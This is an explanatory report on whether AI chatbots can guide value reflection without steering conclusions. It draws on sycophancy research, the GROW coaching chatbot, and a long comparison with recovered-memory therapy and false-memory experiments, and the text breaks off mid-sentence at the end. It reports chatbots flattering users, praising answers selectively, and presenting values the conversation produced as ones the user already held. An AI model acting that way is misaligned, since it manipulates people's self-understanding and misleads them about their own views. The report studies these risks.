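# Can an AI help people reflect on their values without steering the conclusions?

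## What reflecting on values with an AI involves, and what counts as steering

Value reflection is a guided attempt to work out and state what one cares about. Counsellors, coaches and clergy have long guided it, and people now also do it with AI chatbots. In this report, a facilitator is the guide, whether a person or an AI. A facilitator can affect what someone concludes without recommending anything.

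A secondary-school teacher has been offered a job as deputy head. She can't tell whether she wants it, so she asks a chatbot to help her find out what she values in her work. It replies that people in her position often weigh influence, income and time with pupils, and asks which matters most to her. She writes that it is probably influence, though she would miss the classroom. The chatbot says it is admirable to want to make a difference on a larger scale, and asks how she would feel in five years if she had turned the job down. The next few messages are about salary, promotion and what she would change about the school. The chatbot concludes that she values leadership and impact and is ready to grow beyond the classroom, and she thinks this sounds right.

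It may be right. But the chatbot could have affected the result at five points:

- It suggested the answer. "Influence" was on its list before it was in her reply.
- It seemed to expect something. The question about regret invited a guess at what a thoughtful person would say.
- It approved selectively. Her wish for influence drew praise, and her remark about the classroom drew nothing.
- It chose the considerations. Salary and promotion came up; her evenings, her colleagues and the pupils she teaches now did not.
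- It wrote the summary, which dropped her "probably" and kept the classroom only as something to outgrow.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a similar case, in which taking a better-paid job would mean leaving the city the person's partner prefers. A chatbot can set out both sides and leave the choice to the user, yet still spend longer on one side. Such conversations are common. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users sought personal guidance in about 6% of the sampled conversations with Claude, and roughly a quarter of those concerned work.

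### Why a chatbot tends to please

A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made other changes. The resulting version of ChatGPT flattered people so noticeably that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

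This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is usually called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human feedback (RLHF) makes it worse. Even light training pushes a model towards agreement if, among the answers it would give before this training, those that go along with a user's mistaken belief score higher on average than those that correct it.

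Their measure counts only agreement with false statements. A teacher who says she values influence has made no factual mistake, so a reward for correctness does little to train the model to question her. In conversations about values, that reward therefore does less to offset the reward for being liked.

### Values, priorities and preferences

A value is a general goal or principle that a person treats as important across many situations. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies hundreds of studies. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues add that values vary in importance and guide people's lives.

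A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks particular options, such as staying in the classroom over becoming deputy head, and several values may lie behind it. *Value Reflection* (Lee and Law, 2023) makes a related distinction between values, which people judge by importance, and interests or attitudes, which they judge by liking. For example, someone can value health but dislike every form of exercise.

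Most people care to some degree about both success and kindness, so it is usually more useful to ask how much weight they give each. A value priority is the weight a person gives one value relative to others at a given moment. According to Rahman and colleagues, a person's overall ordering of values changes slowly, over years, while the priorities active during a decision depend on context and best predict the choice. Schwartz (2022) observes that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when a choice puts two cherished values in conflict. People are therefore likely to ask a chatbot what they value when their priorities are least settled.

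The original theory names ten values, in four higher-order groups, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values express compatible motives. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so an action that serves one usually sets back the other.

| Higher-order group | Values in it | What it emphasises | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, part of hedonism | Independent thought and action, readiness for change | Conservation |
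| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, part of hedonism | One's own interests, success relative to others | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restriction, preserving the past | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare and interests of others | Self-enhancement |

The circle also divides into a personal half and a social half. Openness to change and self-enhancement have a personal focus because they mainly concern how people express their own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence have a social focus because they mainly concern how people deal with others. Experimenters can place a person's answers on the circle before and after a conversation to see which way the answers moved.

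The values form a circular continuum, like colours on a colour wheel, so the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle more finely, into nineteen values, and tested these on 6,059 people in ten countries. The finer division can matter. The original "security" covered both personal safety and the stability of society. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that they cite, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the view that immigration does harm, but concern for personal safety did not. A facilitator who sums up a person's answers as "you value security" may therefore merge two concerns that lead to different opinions.

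The teacher's conversation has the same problem. Two of the three items on the chatbot's list, influence and income, fall in or near the power category, on the self-enhancement side of the circle. Only time with pupils points towards benevolence. The "impact" in the summary could mean having more say over the school or helping more children, which are nearly opposite motives.

### A values check-in, step by step

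GROW, a coaching chatbot for university students, includes a value reflection of this kind. Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) built it on one of OpenAI's models and published the model's instructions in *GROW*. Its "values check-in" adapts the Bull's-Eye Values Survey, an exercise from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy. In this form of psychotherapy, people clarify their values and commit to acting on them.

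The check-in comes after some introductory questions about the student's background, personality and ways of coping. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The coach introduces the exercise and names the first of four fixed areas of life: work or studies, relationships, personal growth or health, and leisure.
2. It asks what kind of person the student wants to be in that area, or what matters to them there, and takes a short answer.
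3. It asks for a score from 1 to 7 for how close the student's actions come to that value, then moves to the next area.
4. After the fourth area it sums up in two or three lines, points out the highest and lowest scores, and suggests one very small action.
5. It asks whether to save the result. If the student agrees, the system stores it and the coach moves on to setting goals.

The coach brings up the stored values again when students set goals, and each student's dashboard displays them on a dartboard.

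This procedure contains all five points of influence, and the designers had sensible reasons for each. They told the model to offer examples of values so that the exercise would feel more human and less like a survey, but the examples also suggest answers. The four areas keep the conversation short, but a student who cares most about religion or politics has to fit that under one of them. Asking for a value in every area implies that the student ought to have one.

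Shah and colleagues print a sample exchange in which a coach both approves and summarizes what a student says. The student says that being successful and getting good grades matter in her studies. The coach calls wanting to be successful "a strong value" and asks her to score herself on "being successful", leaving out the grades. That may be a fair summary, or it may have turned a worry about this year's marks into a principle for life. The coach did not ask a question that would show which.

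Thirty students used GROW for a week, with no comparison group. Most found it helpful, though one complained that it always agreed and wished it asked more questions. The study measured usability, well-being and how useful students found each feature. It was not designed to find out whether students had held the values in their saved profiles before they opened the app.

Other designs require less of the user. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants reviewed charts of values that an AI had inferred from their past chats. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes a more ambitious tool, a coach that would draw out a person's values and help separate what they want from what they think they should want. The research note also warns that closely related tools could manipulate people's choices.

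### Steering and manufactured values

Steering here means that a person reaches a different conclusion than she would have with another equally competent facilitator, because of who the facilitator is. Suppose the teacher could have her conversation a dozen times, from the same starting point, with a dozen able facilitators. If she came away valuing leadership after some conversations and daily contact with pupils after others, and the difference depended on whom she had talked to, then the facilitators steered her, whether or not they meant to. The definition compares equally competent facilitators because skill also affects the outcome. If a poor facilitator leaves her as confused as she arrived and a better one helps her reach a conclusion, that difference isn't evidence that the better one steered her.

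In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for AI journaling tools, which is that insight and meaning must arise within the user. This is an attractive aim for designers but hard to use as a test, because every question brings in something from outside the user and nobody can reliably trace where a thought began. An experimenter can, however, find out whether two facilitators lead similar people to different conclusions.

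A single transcript is not enough to compare facilitators, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. People's priorities also shift from day to day even with the same facilitator, so a difference between facilitators has to be larger than that ordinary drift. Chatbots with similar training may all lean the same way, and swapping one for another would not reveal that shared lean. A good test probably needs different kinds of facilitators, including a person or a printed worksheet.

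Steering is not always wrong. A friend who mentions something the teacher had overlooked may change her conclusion and do her a favour. A more specific fault is the manufactured value, which the reflection produced but the facilitator presents as one the person already held. Either can happen without the other. A facilitator who says openly, "Here is an ideal you haven't mentioned; does it appeal to you?" may steer the teacher without manufacturing a value. If every competent facilitator would lead her to the same new value, leading her there is not steering, but a facilitator who told her it had been hers all along would still be manufacturing it.

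GROW's instructions have the coach end the check-in by telling the student that it now knows what matters to them. That may be accurate if the student came with settled views, but if they have just picked an example the coach offered, the coach may be mistaking that choice for a value they already held.

### Four outcomes that look alike

At the end of her conversation the teacher says, "I value leadership." At least four different things could have happened:

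- She found a value she already held. She had been volunteering to run things for years and had never put a name to it.
- She formed a new value for reasons she accepts. The conversation made her see how much school policy affects her pupils, and she now cares about shaping it.
- She adopted the facilitator's value. Leadership kept coming up and kept earning praise, and she took it on without weighing it much.
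- She said what seemed expected. She does not believe it, and would tell her sister something else that evening.

The transcript could be identical in all four cases, and the teacher might not know which case is hers. One of the GROW students reported that the values chart was surprising and helped them adjust their priorities, which could happen in any of the first three cases.

Evidence from outside the conversation helps, but some kinds are more useful than others. Her earlier conduct can help show whether she already held the value. Asking her again in private may reveal whether she answered to please the facilitator. Waiting a few weeks before asking is less informative than it sounds, because an adopted value can last as well as a considered one. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values that had detectable effects four weeks later. They also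 note that merely asking people about their values can shift them, so even a baseline questionnaire may change the values it measures.

The hardest distinction to make is between forming a value for reasons one accepts and adopting the facilitator's value, because the facilitator often supplies the reasons too. The distinction depends on what makes a value a person's own, which philosophers dispute. Designers may not want to prevent values from changing anyway, since Lee and Law write that the desired outcome of reflection might often be a change in someone's values or a better understanding of them.

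### The comparison with recovered memories

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists trying to help patients recover memories of childhood abuse helped create false ones instead. Reflecting on values with an AI resembles this therapy in procedure. Someone unsure about their own mind goes to a helper they trust. The helper asks questions that suggest answers, responds more warmly to some answers than others, and combines them into an account, which the person then sincerely reports as their own. In both settings, the helper can shape the account without intending to, and the person's confidence in it doesn't show where its content came from.

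The main weakness of the comparison is that an event either happened or did not. Records and witnesses may be missing, but the event is still a matter of fact, and an experimenter who plants a false memory can know that it is false. A value has no comparable record to check. Past behaviour is an imperfect substitute because people often fail to live up to what they care about, a gap that the 1-to-7 score in the GROW check-in presupposes. People can also come to hold a value by adopting it and acting on it. A teacher who acquires a value from a chatbot and acts on it for ten years does hold it by then, whereas believing in an event that never took place does not make it real.

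Research on memory can show how a helper's questions and reactions shape what a person sincerely reports, but it cannot provide a test for false values. When a conversation manufactures a value, the closest thing to a checkable error is the implied claim that the person already held it. Old letters, earlier choices and people who knew her before the conversation can provide evidence for or against that claim.

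## The recovered-memory episode

A recovered memory is a memory, often of childhood abuse, that a person reports after a period of not recalling the event. In the 1980s and 1990s, especially in the United States, some therapists came to believe that many of their adult patients had memories of abuse they were unaware of. These therapists thought that recovering the memories would relieve the depression, anxiety or eating disorders their patients had sought help for. They had good reason to take abuse seriously, since it is common and children often hide it.

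### The theory behind the search

Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud proposed in the 1890s that the mind can shut a traumatic experience out of awareness. According to this theory of repression, the memory remains stored, makes the person ill, and can return in detail years later. A therapist who accepts the theory has reason to search for hidden memories, because an unexplained symptom may point to one and recovering it should ease the symptom.

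The idea spread in the 1980s. Patihis and Pendergrast, in *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy* (2019), mention the influence of *The Courage to Heal*, a 1988 self-help book for women who had survived sexual abuse as children. Many therapists also had mistaken ideas about memory. In Michael Yapko's 1994 survey of 864 therapists, two in five agreed that people store memories accurately even from the first year of life and can retrieve them. About a quarter of the clinicians with doctorates in one of Yapko's samples thought that a traumatic memory recovered under hypnosis must be of a real event.

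### From a symptom to a memory

Practice varied, and few patients went through every stage, but the process often went roughly like this:

1. The therapist reads a symptom as a sign of abuse. Some clinicians counted complaints as ordinary as sweating and anxiety.
2. She tells the patient what she suspects, and explains that people often repress such memories.
3. They search for the memory. The patient may go "back" to childhood under hypnosis, picture a scene that might have happened, write down whatever comes to mind in a journal, or bring in dreams for the therapist to interpret.
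4. Something comes up, perhaps a room, a hand or a feeling of dread.
5. The therapist treats it as a piece of memory and asks who was there and what happened next. The answers give them more to work on in the next session.
6. The patient joins a group whose members tell similar stories and believe hers.
7. When she doubts the story, the therapist explains the doubt as denial.

*In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs in unconscious repression* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) lists further techniques from the period, including sedative drugs, long rumination and simply telling the patient to remember. Most of these produce mental images, and someone who has pictured a scene many times may later be unable to tell whether she remembers it or imagined it. Experiments on implanting memories have since tested this directly.

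The process starts from weak evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients suffered abuse and have forgotten it, and that anxiety troubles 80% of those 100 and 60% of the other 900. Then 620 patients are anxious, and only 80 of them have forgotten abuse. Learning that a patient is anxious should therefore raise the therapist's estimate of the chance of forgotten abuse from 10% to about 13%. A symptom is good evidence of abuse only if it is much rarer in people who were not abused, and most symptoms that bring people to therapy do not meet that condition.

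Sheri Storm's case suggests that what a patient remembers can depend heavily on the therapist. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* recounts that after months of therapy, she remembered that her father had sexually abused her and that she had taken part in satanic rituals. She later realised that none of it had happened. Other patients of the same therapist had remembered similar events. Memories that come from patients' own childhoods should not cluster by therapist, unless the therapist attracts patients with unusually similar histories.

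### Why no answer could count against the hypothesis

Some therapists who suspected repressed abuse took any response from the patient as evidence of it. If she remembered nothing, they expected that from repression. If the question upset her, it had touched on something, and if she stayed calm, she had cut herself off from the feeling. A scene of abuse confirmed the suspicion, and if she later took it back, she was in denial. Not every therapist reasoned this way. Steven Gold, a family counsellor quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Father Says Doctors Implanted Abuse Memory* (1994), said he never suggested to clients that they were in denial and trying not to remember.

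Reading every answer as support breaks a rule of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient suffered abuse, and let "yes" and "no" be her possible answers when the therapist asks if she remembers any. Then

P(H) = P(yes) × P(H | yes) + P(no) × P(H | no)

The therapist's confidence before she asks must equal the average of her confidence after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks that answer is. Suppose she starts at 30%, thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a yes, and would be 60% sure after hearing one. A no must then lower her confidence to 20% for the average to be 30%. If no answer could lower her confidence, no answer could raise it either, and there would be no point in asking.

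Some people who were abused deny it out of shame or fear, so a single denial may deserve little weight. But a therapist who keeps asking until an image of abuse appears will usually get one, even from someone who was never abused. If each weekly session has an independent 5% chance of producing a false image, the chance of at least one in forty sessions is about 87%.

A chatbot can make the same mistake about values. It can suggest that the teacher values leadership, attribute her hesitation to modesty or fear of change, and keep returning to the subject until she agrees. Her agreement is then poor evidence of what she values.

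### Holly Ramona

Holly Ramona was a 19-year-old student in California when she began treatment for bulimia and depression in September 1989. Her case shows several of these steps. The California Court of Appeal set out the largely undisputed record in *Ramona v. Superior Court* (1997).

Before treatment began, Holly's counsellor, Marche Isabella, told Holly's mother that up to 80% of people with eating disorders had suffered sexual abuse. The mother asked Holly whether her father had abused her, and Holly did not say that he had. At the first session, Isabella asked Holly about sexual abuse and told her that 60 to 80% of Isabella's own patients with eating disorders had experienced abuse of some kind. Holly again reported none. Some weeks later, Holly joined Isabella's therapy group for women with eating disorders, some of whom had suffered sexual abuse.

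During a visit home, a look from her father disturbed Holly. Afterward, in January 1990, she began to see brief images of him abusing her as a young child. She compared them to freeze frames, with nothing before or after, and in some she could see her own face. She was not sure they were memories.

A woman from the group then told Holly that an interview under sodium amytal, a sedative sometimes called a truth serum, had confirmed her own abuse. Holly asked for an interview too, after Isabella assured her that only people with special training could lie under the drug. Isabella and a psychiatrist, Richard Rose, interviewed her in hospital that March. Nobody recorded the session. When Holly learned what she had said, she told Isabella, Rose, her mother and a nurse that she was not entirely convinced it was true. They assured her that she had not lied, and she became convinced that her father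 had molested her.

Holly later testified that the interview had produced only one new incident, a rape of her grandmother many years earlier. Nobody in the room knew whether that had happened. Their assurance therefore rested on their belief in the drug, but it settled the question Holly had come to the hospital to answer.

Her father, Gary Ramona, denied the abuse, and prosecutors never charged him. His marriage ended and he lost his job as a winery executive. He sued Isabella, Rose and the hospital for $8 million. Rose told reporters that Holly had come to him and Isabella with all the memories she reported. Harrison Pope, a Harvard psychiatrist who helped her father, argued that therapists could lead patients "by reinforcing what they do and don't listen to".

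In May 1994 the jury awarded Gary Ramona $500,000. The foreman told the Associated Press that the jurors saw negligence but no malice (Roanoke Times, 1994). The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that they concluded the therapists had "negligently reinforced" false memories. "Reinforced" fits the sequence of events, since the first images came to Holly in a car, outside any session. She told the newspaper she still had no doubts.

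Holly had also sued her father, and in 1997 the appeal court ended that suit. It barred her testimony because she had been uncertain before the amytal interview and convinced after it, and because scientists did not accept the drug as a way of finding the truth. It declined to rule on whether people can repress memories. California law can admit a hypnotized witness's memories if someone recorded them before the hypnosis. The court noted that even if this rule covered amytal, nobody had recorded Holly's memories before her interview. Without that record, nobody could separate what she already remembered from what the interview had added. A facilitator who later claims that someone "already" held a value likewise needs a record made before the conversation.

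### An Italian case on video

Otgaar, Curci and colleagues (2022), in *A court ruled case on therapy-induced false memories*, analysed videos of 14 therapy sessions held in Italy in 2016 with a teenage girl they call Sara. The videos let them follow her account as it changed. Before the sessions, social workers had told Sara that a friend of her father's had abused her when she was small. She had no memory of this, only a blurred image of herself in a pink dress, sitting on a sofa beside the man.

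The therapist asked long, leading questions. Some described what the man had done and invited her to agree. She mostly answered with a nod or a single word. Over the months the image gained details, including the man's face and his hand, until it was, in her words, "not a picture anymore but like a short movie". She also began to confuse the friend with her father, and eventually named her father as the abuser. In 2017 a juvenile court took away his parental authority.

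Otgaar and colleagues present this as a rare case in which a court ruled that a therapist had implanted a false memory. They do not name him, but the sentence they describe, including four years in prison, matches the one that Reggionline reported for the psychotherapist Claudio Foti. An appeal court cleared Foti in June 2023, according to ANSA's *Psychiatrist cleared on appeal in fostering abuse case* (2023). Italy's highest court made the acquittal final in April 2024, according to Espansione TV's *Bibbiano Foti assolto anche in Cassazione* (2024). He was acquitted of causing serious injury on the ground that no such offence had taken place. Radcliffe and Patihis still cited the conviction in 2025 as evidence that therapy can create false memories.

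The transcripts are still useful evidence of how an account can grow under questioning, but they cannot show whether anyone abused the girl. They also cannot show that the therapist alone changed her account, because the social workers made the first suggestion.

### How often it happened

Early estimates of the number of recovered-memory cases relied on therapists' reports. Mark Pendergrast, a science writer, extrapolated from surveys such as those by Yapko and by Poole, Lindsay and colleagues (1995) to estimate "several million" cases by the mid-1990s. In 2017 he and the psychologist Lawrence Patihis instead surveyed 2,326 American adults, recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks and matched to the population by age. They advertised the study as one about "life experiences" to avoid attracting people with a special interest in repressed memory.

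Of the 1,082 people who had been in therapy, 20% said their therapist had raised the possibility of repressed childhood abuse, and about 11% said that during therapy they had come to remember abuse of which they had no previous memory. Among people whose therapist had raised the possibility, 46.5% reported recovering a memory, compared with 2.3% of those whose therapist had not.

That is a twentyfold difference, but the therapists' questions may not have caused all of it. Some patients probably raised the subject themselves, and therapists may have asked more often when they had grounds for suspicion. The survey also relied on people's memories of therapy from possibly decades earlier, and it could not check whether the abuse had happened. *False Memories and True Memories of Childhood Trauma*, a commentary on the study, questions how far the survey's method supports its conclusions.

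It is also unclear what respondents meant by remembering. The most common type of abuse they recovered was emotional, at 74%, while 42% reported sexual abuse. Some may always have remembered how a parent treated them and learned in therapy to call it abuse. They would then have been reinterpreting an old memory, which is much closer to what people do when they reflect on their values.

Only 7% of those who recovered memories said hypnosis had brought them back, and 9% said guided imagery, which is less than the history might suggest. Flashbacks were the most common route, at 39%, and about three in ten people had remembered the abuse only outside their sessions. The survey cannot show what caused the flashbacks, but Patihis and Pendergrast suggest that a therapist, a book or a group can lead people to expect them. A chatbot could create the same expectation without hypnosis.

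Of the people who recovered a memory, 93% still said it was accurate, and about 43% had cut off contact with relatives because of it. *Reports of recovered memories in therapy in undergraduate students*, a smaller survey by Patihis, Wood and colleagues, found that 8% of the 188 students who had been in therapy had recovered abuse memories during therapy.

### Checking the memories against other evidence

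Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues, in *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007), looked for outside evidence. They used advertisements in local newspapers to recruit 128 people who reported having been sexually abused as children. Some had always remembered the abuse. Others believed they had once been completely unaware of it and had later remembered it, in therapy or elsewhere.

Two raters, who did not know which group each person belonged to, then interviewed others who might be able to support the report. They counted a memory as corroborated if someone else had learned of the abuse within a week of it, if someone else reported abuse by the same person, or if the abuser admitted it.

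| How the person remembered the abuse | People | Corroborated |
|---|---|---|
| Had always remembered it | 71 | 32 (45%) |
| Recovered the memory outside therapy | 41 | 15 (37%) |
| Recovered the memory in therapy | 16 | 0 (0%) |

The difference between 45% and 37% could be chance. The zero is less likely to be, because if the true rate in therapy were also 37%, fewer than one in a thousand groups of 16 would contain no corroborated case. But the group is so small that its result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%. An uncorroborated memory may still be true. Abuse often has no witness, and people who told nobody at the time may be more likely to need therapy later. However, Geraerts and colleagues found no link between recovering a memory in therapy and how often people had talked about the abuse.

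They also asked how surprised people had been by the memory. Those who remembered outside therapy had been much more surprised, and within the recovered groups, the more surprising memories were more likely to be corroborated. This fits the idea that people in therapy were expecting to find something. The surprising memories in this study had mostly come to people when nobody was helping them look, whereas a chatbot writes the values summary for the person, so the finding does not mean that a surprising summary is likely to be true.

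*Cognitive mechanisms underlying recovered memory experiences of childhood sexual abuse*, a later paper by Geraerts, Lindsay and colleagues, found different cognitive profiles in people who had recovered memories through suggestive therapy and people who had recovered them spontaneously. The 2007 paper previews these results. On memory tests, people in the therapy group were prone to claim experiences they had demonstrably not had. People in the spontaneous group tended to forget that they had remembered something before, so some of them may have thought about the abuse over the years and forgotten doing so.

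### The dispute over repression

Psychologists call the ensuing dispute the "memory wars". Sceptics such as Henry Otgaar see little or no good evidence for unconscious repression. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* points out that people generally remember traumatic events well, even after long delays. When they don't, there are simpler explanations than repression. A child may not have taken in what happened, may have forgotten it in the ordinary way, or may have understood only as an adult that it was abuse.

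The other side can point to the psychiatric diagnosis of dissociative amnesia, an inability to recall important personal information, usually after trauma. Sceptics reply that this is repression under another name. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes a review of 128 published cases from 2000 to 2020 and reports that none met the official criteria, which require clinicians to rule out other causes such as brain injury, ordinary forgetting and pretence. If clinicians did not rule these out, the diagnosis is unproven, but it could still be correct.

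Laboratory evidence has not settled the matter either. In 2001 Anderson and Green reported that people who tried not to think of a word later remembered it less well. Another group could not replicate the result, and deliberately avoiding a word is in any case very different from unconsciously losing the memory of a trauma.

Brewin (2020), in *Tilting at Windmills*, argues that sceptics are attacking the wrong target. He sees a well-established consensus that recovered memories can be genuine, false or a mixture, whatever the mechanism behind the forgetting. He adds that people recover memories in many forms of therapy, including some that neither use suggestive techniques nor rely on repression. He also thinks the surveys that sceptics cite did not properly measure belief in unconscious repression, because someone who agrees that people can block out a trauma may only mean that people avoid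 thinking about it. In their reply, *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists*, the sceptics welcomed Brewin's apparent doubts about unconscious repression but maintained that belief in it is still widespread.

The dispute is also moral. Researchers and clinicians who defend recovered memories argue that talk of false memory has given abusers a ready defence and made people less likely to believe real victims. Holly Ramona said after the verdict that people were afraid to look at reality. Sceptics answer that a false memory harms the patient as well as the person she accuses.

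The evidence from Geraerts and colleagues supports Brewin's view that a person can forget real abuse and remember it later without help. It also supports the sceptics' distrust of memories that someone went looking for in therapy. Repression is not needed to explain either finding. The lesson for value reflection does not depend on repression either, since both sides accept that a sincere, detailed memory can be false.

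### Whether such therapy continues

Recovered memories did not disappear after the lawsuits. In the survey by Patihis and Pendergrast, the share of therapy clients who recovered memories of abuse peaked at 18% among those who started therapy between 1990 and 1994, and was still about 9% among those who started between 2015 and 2017.

More recent European surveys, which Radcliffe and Patihis summarise, have similar results. In a German survey of 258 psychotherapists, 78% said that at least one patient had recovered new memories in therapy. Half of the Italian cognitive behavioural therapists who answered the question sometimes told patients that they might have traumatic memories they were unaware of. Patients recovered new memories more often when therapists discussed this possibility, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. As in the American survey, the correlation does not establish whether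 the discussion or the memories came first.

Radcliffe and Patihis surveyed 178 British mental health professionals, of whom more than 78% expressed some belief in repression. They were especially interested in therapists who practise EMDR, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the patient thinks about a distressing memory while making rhythmic eye movements. Many health authorities recommend it, and it usually starts from an event the patient remembers. But when the source of the distress is unclear, some practitioners ask the patient to let her mind float back to an earlier scene with a similar feeling. Following a script, they tell her not to search for anything, but a patient who has just heard that hidden memories can cause symptoms may still expect to find one. Experiments on whether the eye movements themselves distort memory have given mixed results.

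The British volunteers were not a representative sample, and a therapist's belief in repression does not prove that they use suggestive methods. The surveys show that the ideas behind recovered-memory therapy are still common and that patients still report new memories, but they don't measure how many therapists go looking for such memories or how many of the memories are false.

Courts are also seeing such claims. Anderson and colleagues (2025) link their return in the United States to longer time limits for reporting childhood abuse, which now run to age 55 in New York, and to laws that temporarily lift the limits for old cases. *Repressed Memory and Dissociative Amnesia in Court* (Mangiulli, Battista and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 77 judges, prosecutors and lawyers in Belgium. Of the 66 who said whether they had worked on a case involving a claim of repressed memory, 28 had, and they reported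 more such cases in recent years. That increase may be partly an artefact, because participants had worked in criminal law for about 18 years on average, and many could not have handled a case in the 1980s or early 1990s.

The question has also come up in research on psychedelic drugs. Researchers treating anorexia with psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, described patients who seemed to recover dissociated traumatic memories. A published comment, *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin*, replies that the memories may be accurate but that the reports do not establish that they are. It advises clinicians without outside evidence neither to confirm nor to dismiss what a patient remembers, because confirmation can strengthen a false belief and open scepticism can damage the patient's trust.

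## Implanting a memory by suggestion

We can't tell from the cases of Holly Ramona and Sara how much of a memory one helper's suggestions can create. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by suggesting to people that they experienced something that never happened to them, then recording what they come to say about it. Psychologists call this memory implantation. Most accept that it can work, but they disagree sharply about how often.

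### Lost in the mall

Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1995. They told 24 adults that an older relative had described four events from their childhood. Three were real. Loftus and Pickrell had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and an older woman rescued them. They judged that six of the 24 came to remember at least part of the made-up event.

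Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people. Their procedure, which follows the original closely, went like this:

1. The researchers ask a parent or other older relative for three real events from the participant's childhood. They also ask where the family used to shop, who came along and which shops the child liked.
2. They ask whether the child ever got lost on such a trip, and drop anyone whose relative thinks it may have happened.
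3. They write the false story around the family's real habits. In one, the child ran ahead to the sweets aisle of a named shop in a named town, lost sight of their mother and cried until an elderly lady helped.
4. The participant reads all four stories, with the false one in third place, and writes down everything they remember about each. "I don't remember this" is an acceptable answer.
5. One to two weeks later, a researcher interviews the participant by video for 20 to 30 minutes. The interviewer is friendly but keeps asking for more, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".
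6. After another week or two, a second interview covers the same events. Only at the end does the researcher reveal that one of them was invented.

The participant has little reason to doubt the story. It seems to come from a relative who was there and has no motive to lie, it names a shop the family really used, and it follows two true stories. The prompts also imply that the memory exists and that more effort will bring it back. Some therapists told their patients the same thing over months rather than weeks.

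Researchers who had not conducted the interview read each transcript and judged whether the person remembered the false event. They found a full or partial memory in 15% of participants after the written survey, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. In the final count, 33 people remembered parts of the event and ten remembered more or less all of it.

One participant who at first remembered nothing described, in the second interview, running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. The participant said, "I have like photos, like snapshots of it in my head", which sounds much like Holly Ramona's freeze frames.

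Recall of the real events also improved with each attempt, from 75% to 87%, so remembering more each time doesn't show that a memory is genuine. In the 1995 study, the rates stayed level from one stage to the next. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the results differed because they had trained their interviewers to encourage imagining and speculation.

Participants rated the clarity of their false memories at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for real events, and were less willing to testify to the false ones in court. But other people had trouble recognising the memories as false. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts about the false event to 1,006 members of the public without warning them that any of the memories might be false. When the speaker claimed to remember the event, these readers judged that it had really happened 70% of the time. When the speaker neither remembered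 it nor believed in it, they still did so 58% of the time.

### Believing and remembering

Most people believe they were born in a particular town, but nobody remembers it. In the same way, someone can accept that they once got lost in a shop without having any memory of it. Experimenters counting false memories have to separate belief from memory, and research teams have done so in different ways. This is one reason published rates for healthy young adults range from 0% to 65%.

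*A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) applied a single definition of false memory to 423 transcripts from earlier experiments. In those experiments, researchers had suggested to participants that they had experienced events such as a hot-air balloon ride or spilling punch at a wedding. To count as a false memory, a report had to show at least moderate acceptance that the event took place, some mental imagery, and some detail that the researchers had not supplied. Reports in which the person ultimately denied remembering the event did not count.

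About 30% of the reports met this definition. Another 23% showed some acceptance of the event but no memory of it. In another 10%, participants described the event vividly and then said they did not remember it, which suggests that some people can picture a scene in detail and still know they are only picturing it. The remaining 36% showed neither acceptance nor memory.

Murphy and colleagues also asked participants directly about getting lost before revealing the deception. Only 14% said they remembered it. Another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened.

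That belief is reasonable and doesn't show that memory has failed. The researchers falsely attributed the story to a relative, and it is sensible to believe your mother if she says that you got lost at five. But people act on what they believe about their past whether or not they can picture it, so a false belief may do as much harm as a false memory.

### How the same interviews yield 35% or 4%

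Murphy and colleagues published their transcripts, and two long-standing critics of the method used them to check the judgements. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin split the false story into six details: being about five, being lost, crying, getting help from an older woman, being reunited with the family, and the particular shop. They then counted how many each person explicitly recalled.

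People whom the original team had judged to have a false memory recalled 1.5 of the six on average. A fifth of those with a "full" memory, and 58% of those with a "partial" one, did not recall being lost. About half described a real experience that resembled the false one, such as getting lost in a different shop. Such experiences are common. Of the 186 people who started the Irish study, 63 had to drop out because their relative thought they might have got lost in a shopping centre.

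In *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, an article for Scientific American, Andrews and Brewin concluded that only five of the participants could reasonably be said to have a false memory. The number depends on what a researcher decides to count:

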